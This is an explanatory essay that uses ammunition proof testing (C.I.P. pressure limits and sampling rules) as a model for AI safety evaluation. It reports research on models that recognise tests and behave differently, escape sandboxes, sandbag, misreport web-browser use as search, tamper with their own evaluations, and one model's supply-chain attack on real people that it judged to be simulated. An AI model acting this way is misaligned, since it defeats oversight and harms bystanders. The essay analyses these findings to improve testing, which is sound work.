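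This resembles the provisional rule for a new calibre, but a cartridge maker supplies a pressure in bar, which every other proof house can use the next day. An AI company may define a tier by its own tests and its own idea of a novice, which would make the tier hard to apply to a rival's model. The provisional period for AI also has no end, because no plenary session is due to replace the companies' figures with common ones.

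### Pass rates in China's standard

China has gone furthest in giving numbers. State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard with the number GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to services that generate text, images and other content for the public. Tech Jack Solutions, in a summary for companies, gives these pass marks:

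- **Generated content:** at least 90% of the answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable.
- **Refusals:** the service must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions, which the tester draws from a bank of at least 500 that it ought to refuse.
- **Training data:** an automated check of a 10% sample must find more than 98% of it acceptable, and reviewers must also check 4,000 items by hand.

This summary is a secondary source, but its rates for answers and refusals match those in the technical document that Chinese regulators used from early 2024. That document, also called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, defines a pass rate as the percentage of samples that contain none of 31 listed risks. The risks range from threats to state power and "socialist core values" to discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable advice in fields such as medicine.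 The document also limited refusals of harmless questions to 5%, so a service could not pass by refusing everything.

The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, which has no legal force of its own. But the Cyberspace Administration of China uses this one when companies file their services for assessment, and Tech Jack Solutions calls compliance obligatory in practice. A public body chose the numbers, as C.I.P. does, and they are the same for every company.

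These pass rates measure how often a service gives a bad answer, but not how bad the answer is. An insult and a call to violence each count as one bad answer. A model could therefore meet the 90% rate even if the remaining 10% of its answers included the most dangerous ones. The ammunition rules, by contrast, allow a few short cracks in a sample but not a single ruptured base. The rate is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the tester picks questions that are likely to produce bad answers.

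Many of the 31 risks are political, and other countries would not want to adopt the list. But drawing questions from a bank and counting failures would work equally well with a different list.

### Does AI lack a pressure limit?

AI now has something like Pmax, at least in the sense that people have written down numbers. China has its limits of 90% and 95%, and Anthropic had its limits of 2.8 and 5. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

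The EU's figure measures an input, the computing power used to train a model, and proof houses have used limits on inputs too. If a proof pressure is unknown and hard to measure, the London and Birmingham Proof Houses may mark a gun with the proof load, for instance 6.5 grams of black powder and 36 grams of shot. German saluting cannon are marked with their largest permitted powder charge in grams. Weighing powder works because the same powder behaves in much the same way each time. Computing power is a poorer guide, since developers keep finding ways to train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

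AI mainly lacks an agreed numerical limit. OpenAI's "meaningful" help and Anthropic's 2.8 times cannot be placed on the same scale, and the EU code lets every signatory set its own tiers. Governments could fix this fairly quickly if they wanted to. A committee adopted C.I.P.'s round multiples of 1.15, 1.25 and 1.30, and a committee could likewise choose a common test and score for AI. Companies would at least know what they had to meet, and the public could compare them.

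The difficulty is that nobody knows what harm follows from a given score. An engineer can calculate the stress in a barrel from the pressure and the thickness of the steel, and then burst a few barrels to check. To get from a model's test score to deaths, a tester would have to know:

- whether the help on paper becomes help in a laboratory
- how many people want to carry out such an attack
- how many of them would fail for other reasons
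- how well hospitals and police would respond

The trial of Opus 4 covered only the planning stage, and testers cannot ethically run the experiment needed to settle the remaining stages. If a committee voted for a limit of 2.8, Anthropic's figure would become binding, but the evidence for it would be no stronger.

AI also has no equivalent of the tested rifle. A cartridge limit of 3,900 bar is safe because every approved Argentine rifle has withstood 4,875 bar, but the systems that a capable model might attack have passed no common test. The same model may be harmless to a hospital that has repaired the flaws in its software and ruinous to one running a ten-year-old version. A regulator could set minimum defences for hospitals, banks and power companies, and base the limit on models on those defences. Without such minimums, the limit has to suit the weakest target, however poorly defended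 it is.

Even the rule about weaker guns has no counterpart in AI. A software company can often replace one model with a stronger one by changing a name in its program. The new model then inherits permissions that were thought safe for the old one, such as the right to delete files or send payments. This is like firing a more powerful cartridge in an old chamber. An AI version of C.I.P.'s rule could require the company to grant those permissions again before running the stronger model.

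### A safety margin without a physical scale

A 25% margin makes sense for pressure because 4,875 bar puts 1.25 times as much force on the same area of steel as 3,900 bar. But a model that solves 50% of a set of test problems is not necessarily 1.25 times as dangerous as one that solves 40%, because the additional problems may be trivial or may include the one step that had been stopping an attacker.

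Anthropic's first scaling policy, of September 2023, set a safety margin in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The company aimed for tests that would give warning while a model was still about a factor of six below the dangerous level. It would repeat the tests at every fourfold increase, so that a model could not pass from safe to dangerous between two of them. The arithmetic is sound, but the method works only if ability rises predictably with compute. Google DeepMind more simply sets an alert threshold on its tests below the level of ability that it considers critical, and chooses the gap between the two by judgement.

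The closest equivalent to an overload is a worst-case test, in which the developer deliberately makes a copy of its model more dangerous and then measures it. OpenAI did this before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, after which anyone could download and retrain the model. It trained one copy to do as well as possible on tasks related to biological threats, with access to web browsing, and another to break into computer systems. It compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its High threshold. The altered copies did worse than o3 in both fields, and OpenAI released the weights.

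Having experts try to push a model over the danger threshold follows the same logic as firing the strongest cartridges in the tightest chamber. If the model stays below the threshold despite their best efforts, it should stay below it for most users. Testers also don't have to define a 25% margin in danger, because they add the stress to the model instead of adding a percentage to its score.

But the size of the overload remains unknown. A proof house can say that a rifle withstood 1.25 times its normal limit, whereas OpenAI could say only that its specialists had tried hard, with a certain budget and the methods of that summer. OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, so the result depended on an earlier judgement that o3 was safe enough. A developer with less skill or less interest in finding trouble would apply a weaker overload and report a more reassuring result. A regulator could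 reduce that problem by setting minimum hours of expert work, minimum computing power for retraining, and a list of tools that the altered copy must have.

Even then, the margin would shrink with time. A rifle that passed in 1990 needs no new proof unless somebody alters it or it weakens. Published weights also stay the same, but the people who download them get better training methods and tools every few months, so a modification that was extreme in the laboratory may become ordinary.

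## Whether the instrument measures the danger

Testers infer the pressure in a cartridge from an electrical signal. The signal depends on where the sensor is, how warm the powder is and how the tester tips the cartridge into the chamber, so C.I.P. has rules for all three.

### From the drilled case to the report

C.I.P.'s *Decision XXXIII* sets out most of the procedure. For a rifle cartridge such as the 7.65 × 53 mm Argentine, the tester uses a barrel 600 mm long with a chamber of minimum dimensions. The hole for the pressure sensor enters the chamber 25 mm from the breech, to within a tenth of a millimetre. For cases of 40 mm or less, the hole is nearer the breech.

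The tester drills a hole about 2 mm wide through the side of every cartridge in the series, checks that no metal shavings remain, and closes the hole with heat-resistant adhesive or silicone grease so that no powder escapes. When the cartridge is in the chamber, the hole must line up with the channel to the sensor. Drilling could change the result if gas leaked out, so the tester compares the speed of bullets from drilled and undrilled cartridges. The speeds should agree to within 1%, or 1.5% for bullets no faster than 500 metres per second. C.I.P. treats these figures as a goal and not yet as a requirement.

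The piezoelectric sensor contains a crystal that releases an electric charge when squeezed. It must produce at least one picocoulomb of charge per bar of pressure. An amplifier strengthens the signal, a filter removes vibrations above about 20,000 cycles per second, and a recorder takes at least 200,000 readings per second. Every laboratory must calibrate its own sensors.

Before the test, the cartridges rest at 21 °C and 60% relative humidity, because powder burns faster when it is warm. The tester stands each cartridge on its base and tilts it slowly into the level barrel, so that the powder stays next to the primer. After at least one preliminary shot, the tester fires the series, recording each round's highest pressure and the bullet's speed 2.5 metres from the muzzle. The tester then removes the sensor for inspection.

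The report must identify the laboratory, the operator, the lot, the barrel and the sensor. It also gives the temperature and humidity, every pressure and speed measured, and anything unusual. Another laboratory could use the report to repeat the test.

Hunting conditions differ from test conditions. A cartridge left on a car's dashboard in August may well develop more pressure than one tested at 21 °C. But heat affects the powder in much the same way everywhere, and the gap between Pmax and the proof pressure allows for the increase.

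### Two correct readings of the same round

American laboratories that follow SAAMI's method measure pressure through the wall of an undrilled case. Their sensor has a curved face that forms part of the chamber wall, and the brass presses against it when the cartridge fires. Some of the pressure is used up in swelling the case until it touches the sensor. The laboratory measures that loss on a sample case from the same lot and adds it to the reading.

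The C.I.P. sensor is exposed to the gas, while the SAAMI sensor measures pressure through the brass wall of the case, so the two often give different readings for the same pressure. SAAMI's method is quicker, and its sensors last longer because hot gas doesn't reach them. NATO places the sensor in front of the case mouth, which also avoids drilling the case. But the pressure rises so abruptly there that the sensor oscillates, and filtering out the oscillation can shift the measured peak.

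The published limits differ too. For the 223 Remington, a common rifle cartridge, C.I.P. allows 4,300 bar, while SAAMI allows 55,000 pounds per square inch, or about 3,790 bar. Some of this 13% gap may come from the gauges rather than from a difference in the power of European and American cartridges.

C.I.P. therefore ties its maximum pressures to the drilled-case procedure, which it calls the basic method. A proof house may use another sensor if it knows how the readings relate to that method, but in a dispute only results from the basic method count. Otherwise, a maker whose lot had failed could look for a gauge that gave a lower reading. The rule works as long as everyone is held to the same method, even if that method doesn't give the most accurate pressure.

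Reference cartridges, which come from a lot whose pressure is already known, help keep measurements consistent between laboratories. If that lot averages 3,500 bar and a laboratory measures 3,600, its staff know that their barrel or sensor gives readings about 3% too high. For a new calibre measured by another method, the 1.07 factor makes the test stricter to allow for uncertainty in the measurement.

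### How the set-up changes an AI score

An AI evaluation also has a measuring chain, which includes the elicitation (prompt, tools and budget), the number of attempts, and the person or program that marks the answers. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed several of these parts one at a time. They worked for government institutes in eight countries and for the European Commission, and they aimed more to improve the method than to rate the models.

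In the cybersecurity half of the exercise, two unnamed models, E and F, tried to solve hacking puzzles from two collections, Intercode and the harder Cybench. The results moved in ways that the testers could hardly have predicted:

- **Prompt:** With the ordinary prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode puzzles. A prompt that asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, a common way to improve results, reduced this to 62.0%. A prompt with a worked example cut Model F's score from 56.5% to 50.8%.
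- **Randomness:** Model F did best at the lowest setting tested, 0.55, while Model E did best between about 0.85 and 1.0.
- **Tools:** When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, both models found ways around the loss. But Model F used 120 times as many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) on Intercode.
- **Budget:** Model F solved more than half of the Intercode puzzles with only 125,000 tokens. Neither model gained much beyond a million. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling its allowance to five million made almost no difference.

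Rewording the instructions alone lowered Model E's result from 67.5% to 62.0%, a relative fall of 8%, which is slightly more than C.I.P. adds for an unfamiliar method of measuring pressure. The budget result is reassuring for these two models, but a more capable model might have made good use of the extra tokens, so testers can't assume that last year's budget is large enough for this year's models.

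Some failures had little to do with the models. An automated scan of the Intercode transcripts found that in about half of the runs the model tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. The scan also flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly forty hard puzzles. A broken test environment can make a model look less able than it is, just as a leaking cartridge case makes the pressure look lower than it is.

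The form of the test matters too. In the other half of the exercise, the models acted as agents, using tools for tasks that involved fraud or private information. The best pass rates for any combination of model and risk were about 60% to 70%, according to UK AISI's summary, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise based on conversation. The comparison is rough because the models and topics differed. Still, a model that refuses a request in conversation may carry out a similar one when it has an email account and a list of instructions.

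### The same models in Singapore and Korea

Governments have been comparing their tests for some time. In its first joint exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (since renamed) tested one model on two platforms to see how differences in method affected the results.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a sharper comparison. The Korean and Singaporean institutes each built their own test environment and gave the same three models the same twelve office tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund. A run counted as fully correct if the agent met every requirement of the task, and fully safe if it handled all the sensitive data properly.

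These are the results for the six tasks that Singapore wrote, with sixty runs per model in each country:

| Model | Fully correct, Singapore | Fully correct, Korea | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea | Both, Singapore | Both, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% | 23.3% | 26.7% |

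Model B had the highest number of fully correct runs in Singapore and the lowest in Korea. A government using this score to choose the most reliable model would have picked a different one depending on which institute it asked. The safety results agreed more closely, and both institutes found that Model B leaked far less than the others.

The two environments differed in ways that look minor. Singapore's agent talked directly to a simulated user, which was an AI model, while Korea's agent had to call the simulated user as a tool. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages. Baek and colleagues don't determine which difference mattered, but they conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built systems, even on the same tasks.

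The simulated users sometimes spoiled a test. In one flight-booking run, the agent reported that it could not find a confirmed reservation, and the simulated customer replied by making up a confirmation number and flight times.

An AI model also marked the runs. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. In one disagreement, an agent had to summarise reports of software problems without revealing secrets, and it read only their titles. The AI marker marked this safe because no secret had come out. The human reviewer thought the run had not tested the agent's ability to protect secrets, since the agent had never seen any.

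### When a model recognises the test

A cartridge cannot detect that it is in a test barrel and burn more gently. An AI model, however, processes everything the tester gives it, including any hints that the task is artificial. If it recognises the test, it may behave differently from how it would with a real customer.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of the runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The figure doesn't show how often the model reached the right answer, or how often the suspicion changed what it did.

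Anthropic has tried to measure that change. Its investigators used interpretability tools, which detect some of what a model represents internally, to look for cases where awareness of a test influenced a real choice. They found this in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from the company's system card, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* by the forum writer cheema (2026). Cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness altered the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair because nobody can correct the test result without that estimate.

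The sandbox results for Mythos 5.2 show why a correction would be useful. A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer system that limits what an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives a model routine work in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful just outside it. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then did something misaligned far less often than earlier models.

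Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 escaped its sandbox less often in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). That would be a real improvement if it carried over to ordinary work.

But Mythos 5.2 also scored higher for test awareness than the three earlier models, and Anthropic acknowledges, according to cheema, that this awareness affects its confidence in a model's safety. The model may have become better behaved, more careful when it thinks someone is watching, or both.

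A model's score also depends on its instructions. O’Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96%. A customer who writes different instructions may therefore get different behaviour.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

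They advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believes nothing is real. This seems right, since a model that can mistake real people for simulated ones could make the same mistake after release. It also means that a regulator can't correct for models recognising tests by adding a fixed margin to the score, because the score may be too high or too low.

More realistic tests help somewhat. UK AISI built coding tests so close to ordinary use that four 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did little better than chance when asked to tell the two apart. In the Singapore–Korea exercise, which also aimed for realism, the agents' output rarely mentioned being in a test. Newer models may be better at recognizing such tests.

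Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers need to examine a model's internal workings, because watching its answers is no longer enough to detect deception. By contrast, a C.I.P. proof house can approve a cartridge without knowing the recipe of its powder, because the pressure will be much the same in the test barrel and in a rifle with the same chamber.

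### Training towards the test

An ammunition maker who knows the test can adjust the powder charge until the cartridge passes. Nobody objects, because a cartridge that develops less pressure in the test barrel also develops less in the customer's rifle, so preparing for the test makes the product safer.

An AI model's score on a safety test can improve without the model becoming less dangerous. Suppose a test puts a model in fictional dilemmas that might lead it to misbehave, and the developer trains it directly on similar cases. Its score could rise even if it behaves no better elsewhere.

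A regulator who saw only the score on the dilemma test could not tell whether the developer had taught the model something general or had prepared it only for the test's questions. Engineers who run the same test every week and keep whichever version of the model scores best will gradually fit the model to the test without meaning to. To tell the difference, an official tester would need a second test that didn't resemble the training, and would have to keep it away from developers.

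### A low score and a missing ability

When a working pressure sensor records 3,500 bar, the cartridge has developed about 3,500 bar. A single success proves that an AI model can do a task, but a model may also fail at a task it can do, because poor elicitation can hide the ability. In the joint cybersecurity exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, so a tester who gave it one attempt at each puzzle would have missed some of its abilities.

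A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the weaknesses of the company's own safety case that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried on its own initiative to sabotage safety research. AISI called this encouraging, but it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

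Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading the reasoning that models write down before they answer, according to IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness*. This evidence is becoming less dependable because models can do more without writing out reasoning for a tester to read. 凤凰网 reports that UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra mathematics problems to solve without writing out any steps. It solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's findings, say that some of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening faster than they had expected.

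IAPS points out another problem that proof houses don't have. Developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated those same models. Using the best available coding model is sensible, but a misaligned model could tamper with the test meant to detect its misalignment.

### What standardisation could cure

A defender of the proof-house model can reply that it took centuries to get from proof without a pressure gauge to the crusher and then the modern sensor. C.I.P. has rewritten its rules for electronic sensors several times, and *Decision XXXIII* cancels all the earlier versions. Even now, a laboratory may use these sensors for a rimfire calibre only if C.I.P. has decided to allow it. Tests of AI agents are only a few years old, so it would be unfair to expect the same agreement from them yet.

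The reply holds for many of the problems in the joint exercises. Institutes could agree on the tools, the budget, the simulated user and the AI marker, and they could check every task for missing files before using it. They could require test reports as complete as C.I.P.'s, listing every run and the exact version of each component. They could also name one procedure that prevails when two institutes disagree. At present, nobody can say whether 58.3% or 35.0% is the official result for Model B.

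AI testers could use a model with published weights as their reference cartridge. Because the model doesn't change, every institute could run it before testing a new one, and investigate whenever the reference model's score was unusually high or low. This would expose many faults in a test environment.

But a reference model couldn't supply a conversion factor like the 3% correction for a gauge that reads high. From Singapore to Korea, the number of fully correct runs fell from 35 to 21 for Model B but rose from 23 to 25 for Model A. A correction worked out on either model would have widened the gap between the two countries' results for the other.

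Fixed settings also have a drawback. C.I.P. can prescribe one temperature for all cartridges, whereas Models E and F performed best at different levels of randomness. Using the same settings for all models may be good enough for comparing them, but to find out how dangerous a model could become in skilled hands, testers must adapt the settings to each one. A standard could then specify how much effort testers must make, but two teams with different skills will still get different results.

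Standardisation could worsen test recognition and training towards the test. C.I.P. can publish its procedure down to the type of grease, because publication doesn't change how a cartridge behaves. A published AI test may end up in the training data of the next model, which could then recognise the questions or have learned the answers. An authority could publish its method and reporting rules, but it would have to keep the tasks secret and write new ones regularly. It would also have to compare each new set with the old one, much as a proof house has to relate readings from a new type of sensor to those taken with the drilled case.

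## How many tests justify approval

A proof house that accurately measures thirty cartridges from a lot of 400,000 still can't be certain how the others will perform. Each test uses up a cartridge, so the rules set how many to test and how large a safety margin to allow for the rest.

### Thirty cartridges from a lot of 400,000

The tester picks the cartridges at random. The London and Birmingham Proof Houses set these sample sizes:

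| Cartridges in the lot | Inspection and dimensions | Pressure | Functional safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 35,000 | 125 | 20 | 20 |
| 35,001 to 150,000 | 200 | 30 | 32 |
| 150,001 to 500,000 | 315 | 30 | 32 |
| 500,001 to 1,500,000 | 500 | 50 | 50 |

The last row applies only to rimfire ammunition, because a single lot of centrefire cartridges, which have the primer in the middle of the base, may not exceed 500,000. A lot of 500,000 needs no more pressure shots than a lot of 40,000, because the precision of an average depends on how many cartridges the tester fires and hardly at all on the size of the lot.

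For centrefire rifle and pistol ammunition, C.I.P. sets two conditions:

- mean ≤ Pmax
- mean + K × S ≤ 1.15 × Pmax

S is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual pressures scatter around the mean. K is a coefficient that C.I.P. chose so that the sum is a tolerance limit: the tester can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the lot lies below it. Other ammunition has to meet a lower standard, 95% of rounds for shotgun and rimfire cartridges and 90% for blanks. K is larger for small samples, which reveal less about the scatter:

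| Shots fired | K for 99% of rounds | K for 95% | K for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.75 | 4.21 | 3.41 |
| 20 | 3.30 | 2.40 | 1.93 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 2.22 | 1.78 |
| 60 | 2.81 | 2.02 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 1.93 | 1.53 |

Suppose a factory loads 400,000 rounds of the 7.65 × 53 mm Argentine, which has a Pmax of 3,900 bar and so a ceiling of 4,485 bar for single cartridges. The tester fires 30 rounds, so K is 3.06, and the mean pressure is 3,700 bar. If S is 200 bar, the tolerance limit is 3,700 + 3.06 × 200, or 4,312 bar, and the lot passes. If S is 300 bar, the limit is 4,618 bar and the lot fails, although its mean is well within the legal limit. At that mean, the lot passes only if S is about 256 bar or less. To bring the tolerance limit under the ceiling, the maker can either load the cartridges more evenly or use less powder.

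Up to 1% of a passing lot may still exceed the ceiling, or 4,000 cartridges in this lot. The lot with an S of 200 probably contains fewer than 20 such cartridges, but the rule would accept a much worse lot. This is tolerable because rifles must withstand a mean pressure of 4,875 bar in proof. If the lot's mean were 3,900 bar and exactly 1% of its cartridges exceeded 4,485 bar, only about 20 of the 400,000 would exceed 4,875 bar.

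Proof cartridges vary too. C.I.P. requires 95% confidence that at least 90% of them exceed 4,485 bar, so an occasional proof shot may be weaker than the strongest legal hunting round. The regime makes a burst barrel very unlikely but doesn't rule one out.

### A second sample

The London and Birmingham Proof Houses allow a lot that fails narrowly to be retested with twice as many cartridges if the result is in doubt and the calculated maximum is no more than 1.25 times Pmax. For the Argentine, that limit is 4,875 bar, so the lot at 4,618 qualifies. The tester now fires 60 rounds, and K falls to 2.81 because the larger sample leaves less doubt about the scatter. If the mean and S stay at 3,700 and 300, the new result is 4,543 and the lot fails again. With an S of 270, however, the lot would have failed on 30 rounds, at 4,526, and passed on 60, at 4,459.

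A retest also makes a bad lot more likely to pass. If slightly more than 1% of the cartridges in a lot exceed the ceiling, the lot has about a 5% chance of passing one test. With a retest, the chance rises to at most about 10%, provided the tester judges the second sample separately from the first. The rules allow no further retest, and a rifle lot that fails again stays unapproved.

AI tests would need a similar limit on retesting. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If its developer could repeat the test 20 times and report only the best result, the model would have a 64% chance of passing.

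### What the bell curve saves

The K table assumes that pressures follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve in which values become rarer at a known rate as they get further from the mean. Thirty rounds can then support a statement about one round in a hundred, because every pressure, even one far below the ceiling, helps to show how wide the curve is.

Without that assumption, the tester could only count the rounds that exceeded the ceiling. If 1% of a lot were too strong, the chance of firing 299 rounds without finding one would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%. The tester would need 299 rounds, all under the ceiling, to support the same claim that 30 rounds support now. The 95% standard for shotgun cartridges would take 59 rounds. The 90% standard for blanks would take only 29, so the assumption saves almost no rounds there.

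Assuming a bell curve is reasonable because one machine loads the whole lot from the same components. But a machine that usually works well and sometimes drops a double charge would not produce one. If 2% of the cartridges had a double charge, a sample of 30 would have a 55% chance of containing none of them.

The functional safety test can only count failures, because a case either splits or holds. The tester fires 32 cartridges from a lot of 400,000, and the lot fails if any has a critical defect. If one case in 20 were liable to split, the lot would still pass about one time in five. A sample this small can't guarantee much alone, so the maker's control of production matters a great deal. The London and Birmingham Proof Houses may agree to different sample sizes if a maker with a quality control system submits a plan for checks during manufacture.

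### Three million trials for one in a million

Most AI safety tests also count failures. A model either gives instructions for making a poison or refuses, and the refusal alone doesn't show how close the model came to answering. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a tester who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

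| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, whereas released models handle billions a day. At that scale, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur in public use.

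A test that finds no failures may also be too small to show whether a safety measure worked. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small model to compare secret passwords in a way that leaks no information through timing. In 2,000 trials each, the model typically made no mistakes either before or after training, so the tester could conclude only that both versions failed less than about once in 670 trials. It took a few hundred thousand trials to show that the training had made failures rarer.

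Three million trials are practical if the answers are short and a computer can mark them. Human markers taking a minute per answer would need 50,000 hours. An automatic marker that wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand would produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to check. If the marker missed half of the real failures, twice as many trials would be needed.

### Requests do not come from one machine

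The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are independent and representative of actual use. A proof house can draw cartridges from a lot that already exists, but nobody has yet written the requests that a new model will receive. People will ask it for recipes, legal advice and help running factories, some far more often than others, so a test that gives every topic the same weight will get the overall failure rate wrong.

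Small changes in wording can matter more than the topic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely several small models were to comply with 309 harmful requests, each given 25 ordinary rewordings by an AI model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. Three million trials of the original question would probably have reassured a tester, although a user could have got a harmful answer by rewording it slightly.

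Attackers don't choose requests at random either. They try many and keep the one that works. Repeating the same request can be enough. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B without any special trick. The model complied with 1.6% of them when they took only its most likely answer, but with 74% at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts on average, an attacker who can make 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of success, by the same calculation that gives the 3/n rule.

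An attacker who finds a request that defeats an AI model can share it, and it will usually work on other copies because they all have the same weights. An overcharged cartridge, by contrast, can burst only one gun, and the next cartridge in the box is probably sound. A model might go for weeks without a failure and then fail thousands of times in an afternoon after somebody posts such a request online. An average failure rate of, say, one in a million over the year would be little help in preparing for that afternoon.

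An AI tester therefore has to check for both everyday errors and deliberate misuse, which need different samples. Everyday errors should be tested with requests in roughly the proportions in which people will send them. Random sampling is a poor substitute for having skilled people search for the worst request, which is what testing for deliberate misuse requires.

### Replaying real conversations

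Developers can test for everyday errors on a nearly representative sample of conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one method. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write another. An AI grader then counts the failures to forecast how often the new model will fail after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI checks the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations.

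OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of its GPT-5 series. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the rate of a failure changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time on the same types of failure.

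For GPT-5.4, the replay's forecasts were only about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. They were better mainly where rates had changed substantially, which is also where a regulator would most need a forecast.

Williams and colleagues greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix.

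The sample is large, but it excludes business customers, software that calls the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Those groups probably include some of the most serious uses. Past conversations may also be a poor guide if people start using a more capable model for new tasks. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so it recommends separate attacks and targeted tests for those.

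An independent tester would struggle to repeat the exercise because, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog, companies usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers. OpenAI tried substituting 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which would still be small enough to catch a tenfold increase in a common failure.

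### Failures too rare to count

Researchers have begun to look for an AI equivalent of pressure in the K table, a quantity that shows how close a model came to failing. Jones and colleagues use the probability that a given request will produce a harmful answer. A tester can sometimes calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, even for a request that the model refuses a hundred times in a row. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities of a harmful answer in a small test, fit a line to them on a suitable scale and extend it to a much larger number of requests.

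Forecasts of misuse from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 86% of the time. Fitting a normal distribution to the transformed probabilities, much as C.I.P. does with pressures, did far worse. Its forecasts of how often requests would cross a danger threshold were typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more, compared with six or seven for the first method. A regulator therefore couldn't simply borrow the K table for AI. The better method still assumes that future requests resemble those in the test, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model.

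Another approach is to make failures more common on purpose and then correct the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives more harmful answers. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The tester needs the model's weights and a grader that reliably recognises harmful answers.

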